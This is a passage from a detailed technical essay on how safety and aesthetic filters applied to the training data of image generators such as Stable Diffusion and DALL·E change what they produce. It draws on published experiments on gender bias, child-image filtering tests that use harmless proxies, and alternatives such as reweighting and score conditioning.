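OpenAI's filters were trained on better labels than LAION's. OpenAI started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then had people label the difficult cases. To reduce false positives, the labellers checked images that the current classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and looked for unsafe images that they tended to pass. It then searched the unlabelled data for similar images and had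 people label those. The filters still removed more images of women than of men, so careful human labelling doesn't by itself prevent this imbalance.

### Correcting the balance with weights

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images from a dataset with equal numbers of each, so two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

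For real images, nobody has to decide in advance which groups to count. OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is then

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of this kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains is counted four times in training.

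A perfect classifier would be useless for this purpose because it would give every surviving image the same weight, and equal weights have no effect. If the filter keeps a share Z of all images, each surviving image is 1/Z times as common in the filtered data as in the unfiltered data, because the filtered dataset is smaller. The classifier would therefore give each one a weight of Z.

The method works only if the classifier is too simple to reproduce the filter and instead learns which broad kinds of picture the filter tends to remove. OpenAI used a linear head on a small CLIP model. With such a head, a picture's weight is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is the fraction of similar pictures that the filter keeps. Given the caption-based keep rates of 0.86 for women and 0.94 for men, a picture of a woman would get about 9% more weight than one of a man (0.94 / 0.86 = 1.09).

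After weighting, the frequency of "woman" was about 1% lower than in the unfiltered data, and the frequency of "man" was about 1% higher. OpenAI lists these two results in the opposite order to the earlier figures of 14% and 6%, apparently by mistake, but either way the gap shrank from 8 points to about 2. The company also trained the filtered generator further with the new weights. Its outputs became much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias, though the company published no counts for these either.

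The weights restore the proportions between kinds of picture, but they can't bring back what the filter removed. If the filter drops all beach photographs of women, the weights make the generator learn more from the remaining photographs of women, such as those taken in offices. The proportion of women recovers, but the range of settings they appear in stays narrower. The weights are also meant only to match the unfiltered data, so any bias in those data remains.

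OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for its next generator, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. According to the card, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. That is consistent with the GLIDE experiment and Stability AI's account of version 2.1, but the card gives no measurements of the change.

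### Bias from other sources

Generators can produce too few women even without a safety filter. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 list no punsafe threshold, yet 77% of the people in its pictures of 20 occupations were men. Women hold most of the jobs in about half of those occupations. Gupta and Brown found that the model underrepresented women by an average of 27 percentage points relative to US employment figures. By comparison, the NSFW detector lowered women's share of Leu's photographs by about four points.

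Part of the bias comes from the images and captions on the web. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the apparent gender of people throughout LAION-400M and compared the data with models trained on it. A linear model based on how often images of men and women occurred with different caption categories predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. A generator's bias follows the proportions in its training data fairly closely, which supports the assumption behind the selection formula.

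The counts behind the 60–70% figure reflect both the web and LAION's filters, because LAION had already applied a CLIP similarity cut and an NSFW filter before Girrbach and colleagues made their counts. In Hong's test on another collection, a similar CLIP cut made images of men about 15% more likely to be kept. The unexplained 30–40% of the bias could come from the text encoder, the training process or errors in the labels. Separating the web's contribution from the filters' would require the same counts for the candidate images before LAION filtered them.

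The text encoder can add bias before image generation begins. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia also compared the encoders' output for their three kinds of prompt. In version 1.4, the neutral prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.931 with the masculine prompts and 0.909 with the feminine ones. In both 2.0 and 2.1, the figures were 0.982 and 0.980. The new encoder nearly closed this gap, but the pictures generated from neutral prompts were still closer to the masculine ones, so a more even encoder apparently isn't enough to make the pictures even. Because the encoder changed, we can learn little about filtering by comparing version 1 with version 2, since a less biased encoder could hide the effect of a more biased filter.

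Stable Diffusion XL, the next version, is even harder to interpret. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL on neutral prompts. XL produced pictures of only one gender for 8 of 10 occupations, while version 1.5 did so for 2. Gupta and Brown also found XL the most skewed of their four models, with 81% men, compared with 70% for the later Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stability AI hasn't disclosed how it filtered the data for XL. The model's main network also grew from about 860 million to 2.6 billion parameters, so the filter is only one of several possible causes of the skew.

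Changes after training can hide or reverse a filter's effect. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) used the prompts "woman" and "man" to test the ten most downloaded models on CivitAI, a site where users share their own versions of generators. Most of the women in the resulting pictures were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The difference was stronger than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, from which most of these models derive. Studying only the popular versions would therefore reveal more about what users had added than about Stability AI's filters.

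Commercial services also change the output in ways other than filtering the training data. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that made the people in the generator's pictures more diverse. For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites vague prompts before the generator receives them. Before OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions for this rewriting, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. These pictures came from whatever early users had asked for, so they don't rule out a bias against women. A generator can produce mostly women overall and still show mostly men as chief executives. To find out what the data filter did, researchers need to test the model without such additions.

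### What aesthetic filters do to the output

The selection formula applies to aesthetic filters too. Abstract paintings make up about 6% of WikiArt, and slightly under half of them would pass a threshold of 5. If nine-tenths of the other paintings pass, a generator trained on the filtered collection should produce abstract pictures for the prompt "a painting" about 3.5% of the time instead of 6%. At a threshold of 6, no abstract painting in WikiArt passes, so the generator should produce none under the formula.

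Taylor and colleagues suggest that generators may inherit the aesthetic predictor's preferences, and that using the predictor may worsen the trouble generators already have with Native American and Persian art. They audited the predictor's scores but not any generator's images, so the link from filter to output is an inference. It is reasonable for broad differences, such as that between street scenes and abstract paintings, but nobody can determine the size of the effect from the scores.

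Two early versions of Stable Diffusion could provide a more direct test. The developers trained version 1.1 without an aesthetic threshold, then trained it further on images with aesthetic scores above 5 to make version 1.2. The two models have the same design and text encoder, and both are public. Someone could give them the same prompts and count how often each produces abstract art, cluttered rooms or women.

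No published study seems to have compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.2. Evaluations tend to start with later versions. *EVALALIGN* (2024), for example, tests versions 1.4, 1.5 and three versions of Stable Diffusion 2. According to the training schedule in that paper, version 1.5 had another 595,000 steps on high-scoring images after 1.2, so about 72% of its training steps used the aesthetic filter. The comparison of 1.1 with 1.2 would still be imperfect, because 1.2 had 515,000 extra steps and its training images also had to pass a watermark filter. But if both models produced the same mixture of subjects, it would be hard to argue that an aesthetic threshold of 5 had a strong effect.

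Controlled experiments with newer generators show how strict quality filters affect performance, but not how they affect the choice of subjects. In *LACON*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, Sana-1.6B, on subsets of 110 million images. Their filters combined an aesthetic score with measures of watermarks, sharpness, brightness and detail.

The table gives their results on three tests. GenEval checks whether a picture matches the objects, colours and quantities in the prompt, and DPG does something similar for long prompts. FID measures how much the generated pictures differ statistically from a reference collection, so lower is better. The last column shows how many times the generator processed each image, calculated from 150,000 training steps of 2,048 images each.

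| Images kept | Lowest aesthetic score | GenEval | DPG | FID | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 | 56 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 13.7 | 9 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 13.4 | 6 |
| 65% | 3.0 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 | 3 |
| 100% | None | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 | 3 |

The strictest filter gave the worst results on every test, including FID, which compared the outputs with a selection of attractive images from the generator Midjourney. Keeping about 65% of the data gave the best results, but beat no filtering by only one point on GenEval. That difference could be chance, given 533 prompts and apparently one training run for each subset.

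This experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the aesthetic score, because the limits on watermarks, sharpness and detail became stricter whenever the aesthetic threshold rose. The aesthetic threshold stayed the same, at 3.0, only between the 80% and 65% subsets, so the small improvement there must come from something else, such as the stricter limits on watermarks and blur.

The strict subsets were also much smaller. The generator processed each image in the smallest one about 56 times, so it may have done badly because of repetition and lack of variety, regardless of which images the filter selected. Training on a random 5% of the data would have separated the effect of size from the effect of the filter. Removing images doesn't always do harm. When OpenAI removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of its dataset, human judges slightly preferred the generator trained on the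 smaller set, so the variety of the remaining images may matter more than their number.

Liang and colleagues also show examples of rare subjects, such as mineral terraces and the morpho butterfly, that the generator drew less well after training on the 65% subset. They attribute this to the filter removing relevant images. But the generator that drew these subjects better was trained on all the images and also received their quality scores as input, so the comparison changes the training method as well as the filter. A handful of examples also can't show how common such losses are.

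*Alchemist* (2025) avoids the problem of unequal amounts of data by comparing two equally large sets of images for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion models. The paper's own method selected one set, and conventional models for aesthetics, technical quality and complexity selected the other. When people compared pictures from the resulting generators side by side, those from the conventional set's generators matched their prompts less well and had more visual flaws.

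After looking at the selected images, the developers concluded that overly strict aesthetic and quality thresholds had skewed the images' content, which made the generators worse at following prompts. They attributed the visual flaws to training on overly complex pictures. The amount of data was equal, so a shortage of images can't explain the difference. But the developers were comparing this filtering with their own method, didn't test the aesthetic model separately from the one for technical quality, and used a different aesthetic model from LAION's. The result makes it more plausible that a strict LAION threshold would harm a generator, but doesn't show by how much.

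## Whether removing images removes the ability to make them

Developers filter unsafe images out of training data mainly to stop a generator from producing them. This can fail even if the filter removes nearly all such images. Every detector misses some, and those may be enough to learn from. A generator can also combine things it has learned from separate pictures. For example, it can draw a hedgehog using a calculator, although its training data presumably contain no such picture.

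The problem is most serious for images of child sexual abuse. Developers can remove known abuse images, like those LAION-5B linked to, but a generator that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography might still combine the two. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove all pictures of one kind or the other. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the main controlled test of such a filter in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed images of children, because it is easier to define who is under 18 than what counts as sexually explicit.

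### What 94% detection leaves behind

The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. They used nearly 10,000 labelled pictures of people from GCC, the web collection also used to test LAION's NSFW detector, and about 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M in which software had found faces. The table shows the most sensitive detector of each type.

| Detector's input | GCC: children found | GCC: false positive rate | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: false positive rate |
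|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best detector on GCC combined a vision-language model with a long list of words that refer to children, and flagged an image if either found a match. The word search also matched parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration", which helps to explain the many false positives.

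About 7% of GCC's images show children. In a billion images with the same proportion, this detector would leave

1,000,000,000 × 0.07 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 4.3 million

pictures of children. It removed 27.2% of GCC, which would be 272 million of the billion images. Only about 66 million of those would show children.

None of these detectors is LAION's NSFW head, and the best ones are much slower than it. The best detector on GCC takes 0.17 seconds per image, so it would need more than five years on one GPU to process a billion images. But LAION's head also misses explicit images, and in one test on images of nudity it missed 2.7%. At that rate, if 3% of a billion images are explicit, about 800,000 explicit images would remain after filtering.

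A generator may need far fewer images. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) compares how often particular people and art styles appear in Stable Diffusion's training data with how well the generator imitates them, and estimates that imitation starts at between 200 and 600 images. This is for a single face or style, though, and the generator had already learned about faces and paintings in general from millions of other pictures. Learning a whole category from nothing may take many more.

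### Combining things learned separately

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used simple shapes to study how image generators combine concepts. In their basic setup, a small generator trains on images of large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. With enough training, it can also draw combinations it has never seen, such as a small blue triangle.

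To draw that triangle, the generator has to get the shape, colour and size right, so the researchers multiplied the three probabilities:

P(small blue triangle) = P(small) × P(blue) × P(triangle)

If the generator's success rates for size, color and shape are each 0.5, their product is only 0.125, but at 0.9 each it is 0.73. The ability to combine them can therefore seem to appear suddenly, although the generator has been improving at each one all along. The same formula suggests that a leaky filter that halves the generator's success with triangles, from 0.9 to 0.45, also halves its success with small blue triangles, from 0.73 to 0.36. That success reaches zero only if the generator can't draw triangles at all.

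Okawa and colleagues warn against applying results from simple shapes directly to large generators, which can combine some concepts but not others. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in new colours, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it changed the background or lighting instead.

Whether a generator can make combinations it wasn't trained on also depends on its type. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) trained generators on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in photographs of celebrities, then asked for the other four. Success depended partly on whether the training method treated images as continuous values, as Stable Diffusion's does, or as discrete pieces. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, found that only some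 generators could draw more objects than any of their training pictures contained. Researchers are still working out why, so developers can't safely assume that a generator will fail to make a particular combination.

### A test with children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1. For each of GCC and LAION-Face, they trained one model on all the images and another on the images left after filtering, with the same settings and starting weights. Running the best detector on LAION-Face would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, so they used a faster one that found 87.3% of the children. The filters left about 9,800 pictures of children in GCC and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

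Experiments with abuse images are illegal and unethical, so the researchers tested a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They recruited 1,135 people online to judge the generated pictures. At least three of them rated each picture, saying how confident they were that it showed a child wearing glasses and how old the person in it looked.

The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

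1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A generator takes only seconds to make each picture, so a filter has to make success very rare before it becomes a serious obstacle. If a generator draws a bicycle with a basket correctly 30% of the time, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one correct picture, and nine give 96%. If a filter cuts the success rate to 3%, it takes 99 attempts to reach a 95% chance.

Creţu and colleagues also used 95% as their standard. The models trained on filtered data needed at most 12 attempts to meet it, only a few more than the models trained on unfiltered data. By the formula, at least 22% of single attempts succeeded, even though the filters had removed about 90% of the pictures of children.

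Filtering made the children in the pictures look at least six years older, at about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8. Perhaps the detectors missed teenagers more often than young children, or the models drew on what they had learned about adults. The number of attempts understates the filter's effect, because a picture of a teenager counts as a full success.

Further training on 1,000 pictures of children undid most of the protection from filtering. The LAION-Face model then needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the GCC model needed one more. The age difference shrank to about three years. Anyone can train a model further if its weights are public.

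A better detector wouldn't solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They couldn't get the model to draw it from a prompt. After they trained the model further on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts to show it wearing glasses succeeded. The model had presumably learned about cats and other Pokémon, so adding this character may have been easier than adding something entirely unfamiliar.

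Art provides another harmless example. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on 9 million photographs after filtering out nearly all artworks. A hand check of 10,000 of the remaining images found no paintings. The generator then learned the styles of 17 artists from 9 to 50 paintings each. In a comparison of style, people preferred its pictures to the ones Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name 76% of the time. Ren and colleagues used a text encoder that had learned only from text, so it couldn't have supplied any visual knowledge of art. Creţu and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from unfiltered images and captions and may have helped their filtered models draw children.

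The glasses test is also limited because glasses are a simple addition to a face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a generator's ability to draw them may differ from its ability to make abuse images. Their results are good evidence that a generator can still make a category of image after about 90% of that category is removed from its training data, but weaker evidence about how hard any particular illegal image would be to make.

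### Side effects on ordinary prompts

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things those pictures show. To look for side effects, Creţu and colleagues generated 50 pictures from each model for each of the prompts "playground", "woman" and "mother".

For "playground", the filtered LAION-Face model produced far fewer recognisable playgrounds, while the filtered GCC model showed no significant change. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and a face at a playground is usually a child's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of GCC's images contain no people, which would have left enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

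The women in pictures for "mother" looked about 12 years older with the filtered GCC model and 9 years older with the filtered LAION-Face model. This fits the selection formula, since the filter removes pictures of mothers with young children and keeps pictures of mothers alone or with grown-up children. The filters didn't make it harder to get a picture of a woman from either "woman" or "mother". The paper's detailed results show no significant change in age for "woman", although its introduction says that young women became harder to generate for that prompt too. The filtered LAION-Face model produced more paintings and other stylised pictures for both prompts.

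Filters with fewer false positives helped only partly. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked significantly older, but on GCC, playgrounds became harder to generate. The milder GCC filter used a language model to judge from captions whether a picture was likely to show a child, and it may have flagged captions that mentioned playgrounds. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, because there was only one training run per filter.

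Standard quality scores mostly didn't change. A developer who checks only such scores would miss the older mothers and the missing playgrounds.

### Does the number of unsafe images matter, or their share?

Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because the same detector misses more pictures of children. A newer experiment by Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), *No Safe Dose*, suggests otherwise. They trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, which included violence, weapons and hate as well as nudity. They then tested each model with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 meant to produce unsafe images, and judged the results with the LlavaGuard classifier.

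| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures, ordinary prompts | Unsafe pictures, risky prompts | Unsafe pictures, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

To separate the effect of the number of unsafe images from that of their share, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 8 million and one of 1 million. Training on the smaller dataset led to more unsafe pictures, 26.2% compared with 20.6%. When they kept the share at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from 8 million images to 1 million made no significant difference. The share therefore seems to matter more than the number, at least for datasets of this size.

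The child filters look stronger when judged by the share of images with children than by the millions that remain. They cut that share from about 7% to 0.6% in GCC and from 12% to 2% in LAION-Face. If the share matters and not the count, the same filter should work about as well on a billion images. But the models in the glasses test could still draw children after training on data with these low shares.

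Friedrich and colleagues also found evidence for both sides of the argument about filtering. Removing the unsafe 1.2% of the training images cut unsafe outputs by about a fifth, with no measurable loss of quality. Nudity and sexual content responded most strongly to the training data, which is encouraging for detectors like LAION's. Hate and self-harm showed no clear response, perhaps because they depend more on context than on how particular objects look.

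The model trained on 0% unsafe images still produced many unsafe pictures. Missed images explain only a small part of this, because the rate of unsafe outputs was still 13.6% after the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged. They think the generator combines safe parts into unsafe scenes. This is plausible for their broad definition of "unsafe", since a violent scene may need only a knife, a person and some red paint.

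Fine-tuning on attractive images can also undo part of the benefit of safety filtering, even when none of those images is unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues trained their models further on Alchemist, a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers rated as entirely safe. The share of unsafe pictures from the 0% model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the model became more capable and realistic in general, and so also better at drawing unsafe things.

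### Where filtering has worked

The public version of OpenAI's image generator GLIDE is the best example of a filter that removed an ability. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how OpenAI removed images of people from a dataset of several hundred million images. Researchers labelled several thousand random images by whether they contained people, then trained a small classifier on CLIP features. They gave CLIP three crops of each image to cover people near the edges, and set the threshold to miss less than 1% of the images with people. Testers then tried adversarial prompts on the model trained on the filtered data, and none produced a recognisable human.

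The filter may have missed some images of people. The researchers checked 1,024 further images and found no people in those the classifier had passed. But suppose people appeared in 0.3% of the images it let through, or 300,000 in every 100 million. Even if the classifier had passed all 1,024 images, the check would still have had about a one in twenty chance of finding no people.

GLIDE's filter probably succeeded where the child filters failed because it removed a much broader category. The models in the glasses test had learned from many pictures of adults, who look a lot like children, but GLIDE had no pictures of anything that similar to people. The public GLIDE was also a small model, which may have made it worse at drawing people. OpenAI doesn't report testing whether further training could restore the ability to draw them.

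Removing all images of people is impractical for most generators, since users complained when Stable Diffusion 2 lost only some of them. GLIDE's filter also had a smaller drawback, in that the filtered model drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less accurately than a model of the same size trained on all the data, probably because it had fewer images to learn from. Other software could also restore part of what the filter had removed. When OpenAI guided the generator with a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, the pair produced some face-like pictures.

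Child-safety groups recommend a narrower filter. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, advises developers of open models not to train a model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two concepts. It rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two ratings. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten companies in the initiative, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI.

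Thorn gives this advice for open models, but Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives open models no protection and closed ones only limited protection. They disagree partly about the purpose of filtering. Thorn also wants to prevent generators from producing abuse images by accident, in response to innocent prompts, which the glasses test didn't measure. A developer can also follow Thorn's advice by removing adult content instead, which would leave pictures of playgrounds and young mothers in the data. LAION's NSFW detector could remove much of the adult content, but it would also remove the many harmless pictures of women it flags.

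Filtering may be more useful when the weights stay closed, because the company can control further training and add other safeguards. Suppose that 20% of attempts at an unwanted picture succeed, that a filter halves this rate, and that a check on finished images blocks nine-tenths of the rest. If the filter and the check work independently, only 1% of attempts succeed, and a user needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of success, compared with 14 without either safeguard. Each extra attempt gives the company another opportunity to notice. Creţu and colleagues didn't test such combinations, and they warn that small obstacles may not stop determined people. If both safeguards rely on CLIP embeddings, they are unlikely to be fully independent, because they would tend to miss the same pictures.

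## Ways to filter with less distortion

A threshold of 6 discards an image that scores 5.99 and keeps one that scores 6.01. When LAION published V1's scores, it suggested an alternative by telling users they could do "custom filtering (or conditioning!)" with the full set. In conditioning, the developer keeps the images and trains the generator on each image's score along with its caption. The generator learns what high-scoring and low-scoring pictures look like, and the user chooses a score when requesting a picture.

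### Attaching scores instead of dropping images

Stable Diffusion XL was the first well-known generator to do something similar. Its developers gave it each image's original height and width so that they didn't have to discard small images (*SDXL*, 2023).

Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024), in *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, did the same with the CLIP similarity between image and caption. They sorted training pairs into eight equal groups by similarity and compared a generator that received the group number with one trained without the lowest three groups. The conditioned generator had an FID of 69.4 (lower is better), compared with 85.8 for the filtered one and 91.9 for one trained with neither method. The filtered generator's pictures matched their prompts slightly better, at least as measured by CLIP (26.5 against 26.2).

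Liang and colleagues compared conditioning with quality filters. They kept all 110 million of their images and attached five scores to each, for aesthetics, watermarks, sharpness, brightness and entropy (a measure of how varied the grey tones are). For the aesthetic score, they placed ten anchors at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and the generator learned an embedding for each anchor. An image with score s receives a blend of these embeddings, in which anchor pᵢ has the weight

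wᵢ = exp(−(s − pᵢ)² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(s − pⱼ)² / 2σ²)

with σ set to half the distance between anchors. A score of 6 takes 49% of its blend from each of the anchors at 5.5 and 6.5, and nearly all the rest from 4.5 and 7.5. Images with scores of 5.99 and 6.01 therefore give the generator almost the same input.

| Training of Sana-1.6B | GenEval | DPG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best filter, 65% of images kept | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
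| All images, no scores | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |
| All images with scores | 70.9 | 77.3 | 12.0 |
| All images with scores, extra guidance | 71.6 | 78.1 | 11.2 |

Conditioning also beat the best filter on a smaller version of the generator and on two generators of a different type, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the FID gain arises because FID here compares the generated pictures with attractive ones from Midjourney, which favors a generator that can be conditioned on a high aesthetic score. The extra guidance requires seven predictions per generation step, compared with two for ordinary guidance.

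These tests don't measure distortion, and conditioning on the score can leave much of it in place. Suppose that 1,000 training pictures have captions about gardens, 700 of them photographs and 300 drawings, and that 10% of the photographs and 1% of the drawings score above 6. A filter at 6 leaves 70 photographs and 3 drawings, so the share of drawings falls from 30% to 4%. A conditioned generator asked for "a garden" with a score above 6 imitates the same 73 pictures, so about 4% of its gardens will be drawings too.

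The conditioned generator can better handle a request for "a drawing of a garden" because it learned from 300 such drawings, while the filtered one learned from only 3. Users can also request a lower score. Conditioning preserves the ability to make low-scoring kinds of picture, but if the developer sets a high score as the default, most users will still get the style that the predictor scores highly. In *Democratizing Text-to-Image Masked Generative Models with Compact Text-Aware One-Dimensional Tokens* (2025), for example, raising the requested aesthetic score produced more dramatic lighting and finer detail.

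A high aesthetic setting can also make a generator ignore the prompt. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) trained small generators on 16 million images, giving each generator either one score per image or seven. The seven scores covered aesthetics, people's preferences, the match between image and caption, and scientific correctness.

| Scores attached | Score requested | GenEval | Aesthetic score of the pictures |
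|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52 | 5.18 |
| Aesthetic only | Maximum | 33 | 6.65 |
| All seven | Maximum | 57 | 6.28 |
| All seven, half the captions machine-written | Maximum | 68 | 6.28 |
| The same generator | Aesthetic at 0.625 of maximum | 75 | 5.24 |

With only the aesthetic score attached, the generator drew a single requested object correctly 74% of the time, compared with 94% without scores. The last two rows come from the same generator. Lowering its aesthetic setting to 0.625 raised its GenEval score by seven points without retraining. A developer who has already trained on filtered data can't make that adjustment. The gain is somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several settings and chose the one with the best GenEval score.

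The training data for this experiment also included LAION's subset with aesthetic scores of 6 and higher, so it did not cover the full range of web images. The method helped less in *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), which used only ImageNet photographs. There it improved results less than CutMix, a simple technique that pastes parts of training images together.

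Some developers write the scores into the captions instead. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion* describes this method for a popular generator of cartoon art. Its developer rated about 20,000 images himself, trained a head on their CLIP embeddings, and added tags such as "score_9" to the captions of the best images. He had considered using ratings from art websites, but these favoured explicit images and popular characters regardless of quality.

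He also made a mistake in how he tagged the images. He gave the best ones a string of six tags, from "score_9" down to "score_4_up", and the generator learned to associate the whole string with quality, so users had to type all six. The tags stopped at 4 because training on worse images would have cost much more, so even this generator excluded the lowest-scoring pictures. *Lavida-O* (2025) describes a more flexible version, which writes LAION's aesthetic score into the prompt as plain text but randomly omits it from some training examples so that users can leave it out too.

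The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* recommends that developers "annotate rather than filter", and the team described watermarks, blurry faces and compression damage in its captions. The team still kept the NSFW checks that its image sources had already applied. This makes sense, because conditioning on punsafe instead of filtering would teach the generator to draw unsafe pictures, and anyone who controlled the setting could ask for them.

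Another compromise is to keep low-scoring images but use them less often. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) sorts images into five quality grades and uses the grades to help choose training examples. A rare subject still becomes rarer in training, though, if most of its images have low grades.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An aesthetic filter could keep the highest-scoring images of each kind instead of the highest-scoring images overall. A threshold of 6 keeps 3,284 (1.3%) of the 249,351 Metropolitan Museum images that Taylor and colleagues scored. The table compares this threshold with a quota that keeps the top 1.3% of each department.

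| Department | Images | Kept by a threshold of 6 | Kept by the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 30 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 548 | 88 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 403 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 | 172 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 | 497 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 | 395 |

Both methods keep the same number of images, but the quota drops 453 European paintings that score at least 6 and keeps 388 Greek and Roman objects that score lower. If the Greek vases score low because the photographs are dim, the quota keeps some dim photographs, though it picks the highest-scoring ones. The quota also preserves any imbalance in the original collection. The museum has 13 times as many images of Greek and Roman objects as of European paintings, and so does the filtered set. The table doesn't show whether a generator trained on the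 filtered set would be better.

For a safety filter, equal keep rates are harder to defend, because each image has a correct label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures of women and 20 of 1,000 pictures of men are unsafe. A perfect detector would keep 90% of the pictures of women and 98% of the pictures of men. To keep 94% of both, the developer would have to let through 40 unsafe pictures of women and drop 40 harmless pictures of men.

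The same conflict arises with imperfect detectors. If a detector misses a share m of unsafe images and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones in both groups, the keep rates still differ by

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − m − f)

where π₁ and π₂ are the unsafe shares of the two groups. With m at 10% and f at 5%, the gap in this example is 0.08 × 0.85, or 6.8 percentage points. Equal error rates therefore produce equal keep rates only if the groups contain the same share of unsafe images, or if the detector is no better than chance.

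Equal false positive rates are the better goal for a safety filter, since its purpose is to remove unsafe images whoever appears in them. LAION's detector falls far short of this, flagging many more harmless pictures of women than of men. A higher threshold for pictures of women would narrow the gap but also let more unsafe ones through. To avoid this, the developer could add weights instead, as OpenAI did.

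To set group thresholds that equalise keep rates, the developer has to know which group each image belongs to. Equalising false positive rates also requires someone to label a sample of images as safe or unsafe. With billions of images, the developer has to use software to predict the groups, and its errors carry over into the filter. A picture of a man and a woman together belongs to neither group, so the developer needs a third threshold for it.

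Grouping by subject or medium is easier, because captions often mention whether an image is a drawing or a photograph. A developer can also adjust the balance later. *Intern Lumina U2* gave more training weight to under-represented or difficult abilities, so that larger data sources wouldn't crowd them out.

### Replacing the classifier

Moving a threshold doesn't help much if the score puts images in the wrong order. Qu and colleagues found that good labels matter at least as much as a bigger model. Without any training for the task, LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.78 on sexual images, only slightly better than the 0.74 of LAION's detector. On harassment, its F1 was 0.19, much worse than the detector's 0.45. After the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on their hand-labelled images, they tested it on five other collections, where it did better than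 all the other classifiers.

Filtering with a vision-language model also requires choosing how to word the prompt, which can affect the results. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the researchers simply asked whether an image was safe, and 0.71 when they gave it a definition and told it to forget its own. A developer who publishes a threshold for such a model should also publish the prompt.

Smaller models have reduced the compute these judges need. *Trust the Model* (2025) trains one with 2 billion parameters to judge whether a caption fits its image and whether the pair is safe. The model kept 3,500 of 20,000 pairs. The paper measures the CLIP similarity of the remaining pairs and the fluency of their captions, but these measures can't show whether the filter removed some groups more than others. That needs checking because vision-language models can have gender gaps of their own.

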